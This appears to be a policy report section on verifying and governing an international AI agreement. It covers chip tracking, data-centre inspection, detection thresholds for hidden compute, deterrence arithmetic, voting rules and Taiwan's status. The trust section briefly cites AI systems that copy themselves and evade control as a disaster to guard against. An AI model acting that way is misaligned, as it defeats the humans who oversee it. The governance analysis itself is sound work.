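The United States and China could each show whether they prefer joint restraint to a race by making a conditional offer. The United States, for example, could announce that it would accept a specified limit, such as a maximum size for training runs, as soon as China accepted the same limit and both had agreed on how to check it. If China declined, the United States would have given nothing up. If neither government would make such an offer even on the assumption of perfect inspections, distrust would not be the real obstacle, and better verification would not persuade them to join.

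A trial would be more informative than further argument about whether countries that import chips can be induced to join. The United States could offer Brazil, Saudi Arabia and a few other buyers faster export licences if they passed a law on testing large models, and outside experts could check two years later whether regulators were enforcing it. If the buyers accepted the chips and ignored the law, suppliers would have to show they were willing to stop deliveries. Their response would be better evidence of the club's prospects than the number of countries that had signed up.

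Economists could also adapt Nordhaus's model to AI by including trade in chips, cloud services and AI models, and by allowing for retaliation. His results hardly changed when he altered how climate damage was divided among regions, but changed considerably when he altered the cost of cutting emissions. The first figure to estimate would therefore be how much each state would lose by accepting restraint. For mandatory testing, researchers could measure this loss from the delays and expenses of companies that already admit outside evaluators. For a halt in development, the loss depends on how much a government expects to gain by reaching superintelligence first, and on how likely it thinks it is to lose control of the resulting system.

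## Whether rival members could check one another

Even a government that would rather stop than race will refuse to sign a limit on AI if it cannot tell whether its rivals are complying. The United States and China would each be giving up a possible lead, so neither will take the other's word. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. Verification could cover anything from the size of a training run to the results of safety tests.

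Members would also have to detect a serious AI project in a country that never joined, where they would have no right to send inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates checking that declared chips are used as their owners say from checking that nobody has undeclared chips. An agency can do well at the first task and fail at the second. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared, but they learned the size of the secret weapons programme it was running at the time only after the 1991 Gulf War.

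### Six ways of checking

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that most recommend variants of the same measures, which fall roughly into six groups.

| Method | Whose cooperation it needs | What it reveals | How ready it is | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips from the factory | Chipmakers and their host states | How many new chips exist and who has them | Feasible now, but no full register exists | Sales and customer lists |
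| Declaring and inspecting data centres | Host state and owner | Whether the declared chips are there | Ready, but needs many staff | Site layout and hardware |
| Checking what chips are used for | The same, and sometimes chip designers | Whether a training run matches its description | Needs several years' work | Models, data and code |
| Satellite images and energy data | Nobody for satellites; utilities for energy data | Large sites and unusual electricity use | Works for large sites | Customers' electricity use |
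| Intelligence services | Nobody | Plans, purchases, hidden sites | In use, with uncertain results | The services' own sources |
| Protected whistleblowers | Staff, and a state that protects them | Any kind of breach | Nearly ready, with uncertain results | Whatever the person knows |

The agency would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, much as in Belfield's proposed registry. Koopmanschap and Barten think this could work even if small numbers of chips became dangerous, because the agency would track each one and members could halt production as a last resort. Existing chips are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest but would still miss roughly a million. Governments have not tracked chips very well through export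 controls either. Cases reported in indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000 of the H100-equivalents smuggled to China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

Inspecting data centres is the most familiar method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as "currently deployable" but says visits are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors could do some of the work remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares site visits with video inspections, which are intrusive mainly during installation, and with location checks of the kind Belfield suggested. Location checks are the least intrusive of the three, but nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls.

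An inspector who has counted the chips still doesn't know what they are computing. One solution that Baker and colleagues discuss is to repeat part of the work. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records what it did between them. Inspectors then pick some intervals at random and rerun them on other chips to see whether they get the same result. If the developer lied about 5% of the intervals, the chance that 60 random checks would include at least one of the lies is

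1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

If the run had 10,000 intervals, repeating 60 of them would take 0.6% of the original compute. Power meters, or devices that record the traffic between chips, would help show whether the chips had also done undeclared work.

Checking a developer's work by repeating it requires the model, the data and the code, which the developer most wants to protect. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, therefore proposes a data centre that both sides have examined and trust, where the checks could run without revealing the developer's files. It concludes that checking AI work in data centres appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, and think that until researchers make substantial progress, states could probably get around both the checking features built into chips and the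 devices attached to them.

Methods that rely on people need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which provided for no routine inspections, and then employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after well over a decade of cheating, when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

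Checking limits on research depends even more on information from people, because satellites can't detect a new idea. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such limits, including some for finding covert projects. Scher and colleagues think interviews and whistleblowers could work because so few people have the skills the research requires.

### How large a project could stay hidden

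Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how easily outsiders could find data centres of different sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Power | If nobody tries to hide it | If a state tries to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Easy to find | Hard to hide, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Mostly findable | May stay hidden |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Hard to tell from other buildings | Likely to stay hidden |
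| 100 | About 0.1 MW | No distinctive sign from outside | Likely to stay hidden |

The 10 MW boundary rests on a single piece of open research, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but they don't publish their results.

A project with 7,900 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP within a year. If a model trained with that much compute is dangerous, a project near the limit of what satellites can find could already produce a dangerous model.

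Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculates that 16 H100s with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. The chips also run day and night, while most businesses use far less power after closing time. Utilities already find illegal loads of this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were once stealing power at some 4,000 sites, each drawing roughly 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility cut the theft by more than 80%, partly by comparing the power it sent out with the power its customers' meters recorded.

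If the owner had disguised the site, the records could only narrow the search. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios inspectors would need about 30,000 visits a year in the United States to have a 95% chance of finding at least one site in a secret network. American workplace safety inspectors make about that many visits a year, but the IAEA makes only about a tenth as many worldwide.

A single large site would be easier to find. Parshall estimates that completing a run of 10^27 FLOP within two years would take about 20,000 H100s, drawing 32 megawatts. The estimate assumes the chips run constantly at nearly 80% of their rated speed. At a more typical 40%, the project would need about 40,000 chips and would be more conspicuous.

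Parshall is mainly concerned with private offenders whose own government is looking for them, so these results may not contradict *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which concludes that a state could probably hide separate clusters of 5,000 chips each if it had the chips. Energy data could help American officials find a secret cluster in Ohio, but would help much less against the Chinese government, which could withhold its utilities' records. Against a state, the agency has to rely on knowing how many chips the state could have obtained.

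If the agency tracked all new chips, the hidden stock would stop growing, but it might not become less dangerous. Suppose a fifth of the hidden chips failed each year. After three years, 51% would still work (0.8^3). If algorithms tripled in efficiency each year, the remaining chips could do about 14 times as much as the whole stock could at the start (0.51 × 27). Even if restrictions on research slowed the improvement to 50% a year, the rate Parshall uses for a strict treaty, they could do 1.7 times as much.

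### Who would inspect

The United States and Russia inspected each other without any international staff under New START, the 2010 treaty that capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Each could make 18 visits a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, but the hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design. Every missile had a unique identification number, as every chip would under an AI agreement. By early 2023, the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

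Inspections under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Rivals can inspect each other in detail for years, but the arrangement may fail when they most need the information.

Eighteen visits a year would also be too few for AI. In a country with 300 large data centres, inspectors would need almost 17 years to visit each one. They could instead stay at the most important sites. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) mentions that earlier arms-control treaties allowed this, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Under that treaty, the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles. For 13 years, American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile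 factory, and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors lived next to a plant in Utah.

An international staff would do the checking for all the members that cannot check a superpower themselves. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that an electronic certificate about an AI system is only as useful as the authority that verifies it, so countries that share an authority can rely on one another's certificates. The IAEA already works for many countries at once. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that most of its inspections are routine and that their frequency depends on the type of plant and the amount of nuclear material. The IAEA can also ask for a special inspection when it lacks information, but a state can refuse. North Korea refused one in 1993 and then announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In an AI agency, each rival might also suspect that some inspectors were working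 for the other.

Argentina and Brazil, which once had competing nuclear programmes, have combined rival and international inspection since the early 1990s. Their inspectors check each other's plants through a joint agency, and the IAEA inspects both countries. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would do the same for the United States and China. Combining the two kinds of inspection seems better than using either alone, although it costs more and lets more people see each site. A rival's inspectors have the strongest motive to find a violation, and the international staff can confirm it for countries that trust neither side.

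The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule for inspecting suspicious sites than the draft, which gives each founder a veto. Under the convention, a member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. No member has ever used this right, perhaps because governments consider it too hostile, so even a good rule may not lead to many inspections.

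### Whether a pact needs trust

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries can make a pact without trusting each other. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, would limit the pact to preventing disasters that neither government wants, such as AI systems that copy themselves and evade control. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs and on which kinds of development to slow or pause if those signs appeared. Wagman argues that verification would not have to be perfect as long as cheating was "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly".

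The formula for deterrence by sabotage also applies here: cheating doesn't pay if the chance of being caught is above G / (G + L), where G is the gain from success and L the loss from being caught. Suppose that inspectors, spies and whistleblowers each have a 50% chance of exposing a project, independently of one another. Together they have a chance of

1 − 0.5^3 = 87.5%

With G at 10 and L at 2, as in the sabotage example, the chance of detection has to be above 83%, so three mediocre methods are just enough. If the penalty, L, rises to 10, a chance above 50% is enough. But if a government thinks superintelligence would let it dominate the world and G is 1,000, a penalty of 10 deters it only if the chance of detection is above 99%. The methods may also fail together, since a small, loyal team could defeat both spies and whistleblowers.

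Wagman's argument therefore works best for governments that see the most dangerous systems as a threat to themselves. A government that expected to lose control of superintelligence would have little reason to build it in secret. Some of the warning signs would also be hard for a rival to observe. Inspectors can see that a company has doubled its chips, but they would need access to its internal records to learn how much of its research is done by AI systems. A pact based on such signs might need more intrusive inspections than a cap on chips would.

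Scher and colleagues also assume that each side will suspect the other of hiding chips. They think verification is practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. But they admit that a secret state project is one way their agreement could fail, and that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of such a project against the danger of abandoning the agreement.

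Rodriguez and Cox, whose figures underlie AI 2040's *Plan A*, are more optimistic. They estimate that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that monitoring hardware would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new one. The remaining 1% is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in less than five months. This is less of a problem under Plan A than under the draft treaty, because Plan A's members keep developing AI in the open and expect to stay ahead of any project that uses smuggled chips, while the treaty's members would have stopped development and would have no such lead.

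In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) call meaningful verification "almost impossible against an adversary regime", partly because the same model can do both harmless and harmful work. They also expect American courts to enforce a treaty at home while China ignores it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check independently, and that there is no equivalent way to detect harmful AI behaviour in advance.

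It is hard to judge how a model is used or will behave, but this matters less for limits on chips and training runs, which inspectors can measure physically. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want strict controls on chips, including those already in circulation, which would require much the same tracking as a treaty. They are right that the American and Chinese legal systems differ. An American engineer could report a violation to a court or a newspaper, while a Chinese engineer who reported one might be imprisoned, so whistleblowers would probably reveal more about the United States than about China.

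The history of the missile treaty supports both sides. Inspectors confirmed that the missiles were gone, but Russia later developed a new one that violated the treaty. American intelligence noticed, and Washington publicly accused Russia in 2014. Russia kept the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Better inspections alone would not have saved the treaty, because the United States had detected the violation but failed to put enough pressure on Russia to end it.

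### Tests that governments could run now

A blind search could help settle the dispute over hidden projects. A government could leave some clusters of 500, 5,000 and 20,000 chips off a register and ask an independent team to find them, first with satellite images alone and then with electricity records as well. The results would show how the chance of detection falls as clusters get smaller, and how many sites with no hidden cluster the team would have to visit. If the team kept missing clusters of 20,000 chips, a strict limit on training would be very hard to enforce, at least until the agency had tracked nearly every chip.

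*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that export controls could provide another trial. The United States could require location checks on the chips it exports and compare the reported locations with findings from site visits. If smuggling fell from hundreds of thousands of chips to a few thousand, counting chips from the factory onward would look much more credible. Engineers could also build a small version of the shared data centre and invite expert teams to cheat. The engineers would need to catch nearly all false declarations without exposing a developer's model or accusing honest developers too often.

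The United States and China could eventually run such a test together. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site, to settle an argument about whether their instruments could verify a limit on the size of tests. The two countries ratified the treaty setting that limit in 1990, 16 years after signing it. For AI, each side could train a small model in a data centre fitted with the other's monitoring devices, and sometimes run a second job that it had not declared. Neither would have to reveal a valuable model, and both would learn how often the devices caught the undeclared jobs.

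## Who may sign, who holds the seats, and the position of Taiwan

A state can sign an agreement and still have no say in running it. Brazil could join the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty without ever getting a vote on its council. Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips behind most of the world's AI computing power, probably could not sign as a state. An agency's rules on votes and legal standing therefore affect who will join and what the agency can do.

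### How the IAEA divided its seats

In 1956, a few states had nearly all the nuclear technology, and dozens of others wanted a say in controlling it. Under the IAEA Statute, the agency would be created once 18 states had ratified, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. No single state could block it. The four Western allies on that list could have gone ahead without the Soviet Union, which would have needed at least two of them.

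An AI agency could copy this clause and name China, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States. Any three would be enough, so Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea could start the agency without China or the United States, the leading AI powers. Their absence would be acceptable for an agency that sets testing standards, but it would make a limit on training useless.

Each IAEA member has one vote at the yearly General Conference, but a 35-member Board of Governors makes most of the important decisions. Each year the outgoing board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", plus the most advanced member from any of eight regions not represented among the ten. In practice this fills 13 seats. The conference elects the other 22 members by region for two-year terms. Each board member has one vote, and most decisions need only a majority of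 those voting. In June 2025, the board declared Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, although China and Russia voted against.

*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) describes the bargaining behind these seats. India warned that a board dominated by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation" in the atomic age. Belgium argued that uranium producers were entitled to seats because the agency could not exist without them. The founders reserved two seats for a group of producers that included Belgium, whose uranium came from the Congo, then a Belgian colony with no seat of its own. The Netherlands could make Belgium's argument today about lithography machines, and South Korea could make it about memory chips.

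The board has grown more slowly than the agency since then. It had 23 members when the agency had 60, and it has 35 now that the agency has about 180, so the share of members with a seat has fallen from 38% to 19%. In 1999 the General Conference voted to enlarge the board to 43, but two-thirds of all members must accept the change. By 2025 that meant 120 states, and only 68 had accepted, eight of them after 2017. At that rate of one a year, the change would take effect in about 2077, even if no new states joined the agency.

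Twelve members also belong to no regional group, so they cannot stand for election. Kazakhstan tried for more than thirty years to join a group, and the Far East group admitted it after the 2025 conference.

Adding a powerful state was much easier. When China joined the agency in 1984, the board agreed to create a seat for it "unanimously and even without any discussion", as Mayhew notes. An AI agency that began without the United States or China could probably add seats for them just as quickly. Weaker states have good reason to secure seats in the founding text, because they may otherwise wait decades for an amendment.

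### Vetoes and weighted votes

Other organisations give their most powerful members more protection. In the UN Security Council, the five permanent members each have a veto. In the International Monetary Fund, a member's votes depend mainly on how much it pays in (its quota), which reflects the size of its economy. The biggest changes need 85% of the votes, so the United States, with about 16.5%, can block them alone.

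| Body | What a decision needs | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA board | A majority of those voting, with one vote each | Nobody |
| UN Security Council | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States |
| IMF | A majority of weighted votes, or 85% for the biggest changes | The United States, for the biggest changes |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Consensus or, failing that, two-thirds of those voting | Nobody |
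| Draft treaty's Executive Council | Consensus | China, the United States |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* drafts a treaty whose council is much closer to a Security Council with two members than to the IAEA's board, the model named in the commentary. The two members could invite other parties to some meetings to see sensitive information and join the debate, but not to vote. Only council members would pay for the regular budget, so the other parties would not have to fund a body they could not control.

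The nuclear powers could accept an IAEA board that might outvote them because the agency had no authority over their weapons. No American government is likely to let a simple majority of 35 states set the maximum size of an American training run. The United States would therefore probably join an agency that imposes limits only if it had some kind of veto or weighted vote, and China would ask for the same.

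Special rights are hard to remove when the balance of power changes. The same five countries have held permanent seats on the Security Council since 1945. In 2010, the IMF's members agreed to a reform that raised China's share of the votes from about 4% to 6%, but the US Congress took five years to approve it. In the meantime, China launched its own international development bank. Countries' shares of AI compute could change by far more than two percentage points in five years.

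### Votes in proportion to compute

Suppose an AI agency has 50 members and adopts rules by a two-thirds majority. The United States hosts 72% of the members' compute, China hosts 10%, and the other 48 members share 18% equally. The agency could distribute votes by compute, equally, or half by each method. With the mixed method, the American share would be

½ × 72% + ½ × 2% = 37%

| How the agency distributes votes | United States | China | 48 others together |
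|---|---|---|---|
| By compute | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| Half by compute, half equally | 37% | 6% | 57% |
| Equally | 2% | 2% | 96% |

If votes depended only on compute, the United States could pass any rule even if all 49 other members opposed it. If all members had equal votes, the other 48 could impose a rule on both the United States and China. Under the mixed method, the United States could block any rule because it would have more than a third of the votes. To pass a rule without China, it would need the support of 25 of the 48 smaller members, while China would need 24 of them to block one.

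China would surely reject the mixed method too. Its share of the world's compute is small partly because the United States restricts its access to chips, so American export controls would reduce China's share of the votes. China would also have to declare its smuggled chips, perhaps a third of its total, if it wanted votes for them. For other countries, votes might be a useful reward for declaring chips honestly. But the formula would also give states a reason to build more compute, when the agency is meant to slow its growth, unless the agency fixed the shares at a particular year's levels.

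A double majority would avoid some of these problems. The agency could require the consent of the United States and China, and also a majority of the other members. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer adopted a similar rule. At first, two-thirds of its parties could tighten the limits for everyone if those parties accounted for at least half of consumption. In 1990, when the members wanted China and India to join, they replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of developing countries and of the other parties.

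The IAEA has not found a formula for dividing seats that everyone considers fair. In 1988 a working group considered dividing them by number of states, population, nuclear power, research, uranium production or financial contributions. Mayhew quotes the group's conclusion about "the futility of adopting any single factor". A decade later, experts largely agreed on which criteria mattered but not on how much weight to give each.

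### Three ways to include Taiwan

Only about a dozen states recognise Taiwan. In 1971, the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing, which argues that the decision confirmed Taiwan as part of China. The United States says the decision settled only who represents China. Beijing opposes Taiwan's membership of organisations reserved for states, and the IAEA Statute admits only states. Even at the first summit of the American-led Pax Silica, Taiwan was a guest, not a signatory. An AI agency that copied the IAEA's rule would exclude Taiwan's government, which has authority over the factories where inspectors could most easily count new chips.

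The WTO's founding agreement allows "any State or separate customs territory" with full control of its own trade relations to join (WTO 2021). According to *An Entity Sui Generis in the WTO*, Taiwan applied to the organisation's predecessor on 1 January 1990 as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu". A working party of the WTO and its predecessor met eleven times to examine the application. Taiwan became a member on 1 January 2002, three weeks after China.

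An AI agency could similarly admit any customs territory that licenses its own chip exports. Taiwan would then have a vote and a direct duty to report what TSMC produces, and inspectors could arrange visits with officials in Taipei. Beijing would probably object to giving a rival government equal rights. It might insist on joining first and on "Chinese Taipei", the name Taiwan already uses in several organisations. Hong Kong, also a WTO member, might qualify, and Taipei could object that this gave Beijing a second vote.

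Taiwan is a full member of the WTO but still faces disputes over its name there. In March 2026, it withdrew from a WTO ministerial conference in Cameroon because the visas described its delegates as coming from "Taiwan, Province of China". Taiwan's WTO delegation objected in its *Statement on our Involuntary Absence of the MC14* (2026) that the phrase implied the sovereignty of another member. It confirmed the withdrawal in a *Statement on Visa Exemption* (2026) after negotiations with Cameroon failed. An AI agency would need a host country that is firmly obliged to admit every delegation, since Taiwan could hardly vote if its officials could not attend.

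Taiwan has one of the world's largest fishing fleets, so a commission to protect Pacific tuna would have achieved little without it. In September 2000, Taiwan signed WCPFC's *Arrangement for the Participation of Fishing Entities* (2000), a one-page document separate from the main treaty. It signed as a "fishing entity" called Chinese Taipei and declared that it intended to follow the treaty's rules and take part in the commission. The only other signatory was the chairman of the negotiations, so no government had to sign a treaty with Taiwan.

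The status has limits. In a similar body for the North Pacific, Taiwan can vote, but its delegates cannot serve as chair or vice-chair, according to Taipei Times (2013). The Atlantic tuna commission, ICCAT, wrote its definition of a fishing entity so that only Taiwan qualifies.

An AI agency could create a "chip-producing entity" in the same way. The agency could inspect Taiwan's factories and hold Taiwan to the same rules as everyone else, and Taiwan could vote. Beijing might accept this more easily than a customs territory because the title doesn't refer to government. But chips matter far more to Beijing than tuna does, and it could demand that Taiwan stay off the agency's council. Taiwan would then be opening the industry's most important factories to inspection with less chance of a council seat than a small state such as Lesotho.

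The IAEA inspects nuclear sites in Taiwan, although Taiwan is not a member. The United States first inspected the sites itself, under a 1955 agreement, and handed the job to the IAEA in 1964, according to *IAEA*, from Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission. The United States, Taiwan and the IAEA signed a new agreement in December 1971, six weeks after Taiwan lost its place at the UN. The agreement relies on a clause in the IAEA Statute that lets the agency inspect under a bilateral deal if both parties to the deal ask.

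*The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (IAEA, 1972) sets out the procedure. When the United States sends nuclear material or equipment to Taiwan, the two governments jointly notify the agency, normally within two weeks of its arrival. The agency then has 30 days to confirm that it has added the items to its inventory or to explain that it cannot apply safeguards to them. While an item is on the inventory, the agency can inspect it and the United States gives up its own right to do so. If the agency can no longer apply safeguards to the item, it comes off the inventory and the United States regains that right.

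This arrangement survived the end of diplomatic relations between Washington and Taipei in 1979. In 1998, Taiwan accepted stricter inspections through an exchange of letters with the IAEA. The White House told Congress in 2014 that Taiwan's political status prevented it from formally joining non-proliferation treaties, but that the United States regarded it as bound by two of them. That year, two nominally unofficial institutes signed a new nuclear cooperation agreement on behalf of "the authorities" they represented.

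Scher and colleagues suggest the same solution for their draft treaty. The United States and Taiwan could ask an AI agency to inspect TSMC's plants and record every advanced chip that leaves them. The United States would have an obvious reason to take part, since American companies design most of those chips. The agency could count new chips without deciding whether Taiwan was a state, but Taiwan would have no vote.

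Beijing did not end Taiwan's nuclear arrangement when it joined the IAEA, so it can evidently tolerate an existing arrangement. But under the draft treaty, at least, Beijing would have to approve a new one for AI, and it might refuse to let the United States act as Taiwan's partner.

Taipei would have stronger objections to the draft, because a Chinese inspector could stop a medium-sized training run at a Taiwanese university and the council could cap TSMC's output. Worst, any party may use force against a suspected violator without asking the council first, so Beijing could cite missing chips as grounds for a blockade. Taiwan would be unwise to accept inspections on these terms. It would need inspectors from countries other than China and a clear rule that a dispute over chips never justifies force against it.

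The nuclear arrangement also depended on American pressure. In 1988, a Taiwanese engineer who had been passing information to the CIA defected with evidence of a secret weapons programme, and the United States made Taiwan close its largest research reactor. The United States would be less impartial about AI, because American companies are TSMC's most important customers.

Inspection without membership is still probably the best first step, because it requires no new category of member and membership could take years, as Taiwan's twelve-year application to the WTO did. Taiwan could later receive a vote as a chip-producing entity. TSMC's plants in Arizona and Japan raise none of these problems because the American and Japanese governments could admit inspectors themselves.

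### The European Union and host states

The European Union is not a state either, but other governments are used to dealing with it. The WTO agreement lists the European Communities, the EU's predecessor, among the original members. The WCPFC convention on Pacific tuna has a category for regional organisations whose member states have given them power to make binding decisions. The Council of the EU (2004) approved the European Community's accession to that convention.

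An AI agency would need a clause letting the EU join, because the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It would also need the national governments, because the Netherlands decides on export licences for ASML's machines and each government runs its own intelligence services. The WTO gives the EU as many votes as it has member states in the organisation, now 27, as long as they do not vote separately. The United States might dislike that rule in an agency where it had one vote. For inspections, the EU could copy Euratom, its nuclear body, whose inspectors already work alongside the IAEA's in Europe.

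Foreign-owned data centres would complicate any compute-weighted vote. Suppose an American company owns 500,000 H100-equivalents in the United Arab Emirates, or 2.5% of the world's 20 million. If the agency counted compute by location, the Emirates would get votes for machines that an American company controlled. If it counted by owner, the United States would get those votes, even though the Emirates had to admit the inspectors. The agency could split the weight and credit each country with 1.25%.

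Inspections would also need both governments' help, and some host states may give up part of their authority. In 2025, Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let certain data centres on its territory operate under foreign law. The agency's charter should therefore require both governments to allow inspections, whatever they have agreed between themselves.

### Power for compute holders and consent from everyone else

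The United States and China would not accept limits that other states could impose on them, and many other states would resent limits that those two could impose alone. If the states with the most computing power have too little say in the agency, they will stay out and keep most of the world's chips outside its rules. If they have too much, other governments may refuse inspections or let companies build data centres beyond the agency's reach. The agency needs both groups because a small share of the world's chips may be enough for a dangerous training run.

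Different decisions could have different voting rules. A board like the IAEA's, with some seats for the leading AI states and others for each region, could adopt testing standards by simple majority. A new limit on training would need the consent of the United States, China and most other members. No state should be able to veto an inspection on its own territory.

Raising a limit could also require approval from a majority of the other members, because their people would share the danger. The draft treaty lets the United States and China relax the rules whenever they agree, which they might do if both decided the economic benefits were worth the risk. A country with no frontier developer would see less of the benefit and might judge the risk differently. Requiring a majority would take some flexibility from the two powers, but the other members could not use it to impose anything new on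 them.

The agency should review the seats for leading AI states every few years, using criteria in its charter, so that a newcomer could gain a seat without waiting for an amendment. The founders would still have to agree on those criteria, and the IAEA's members have failed to agree on similar criteria since the 1980s.
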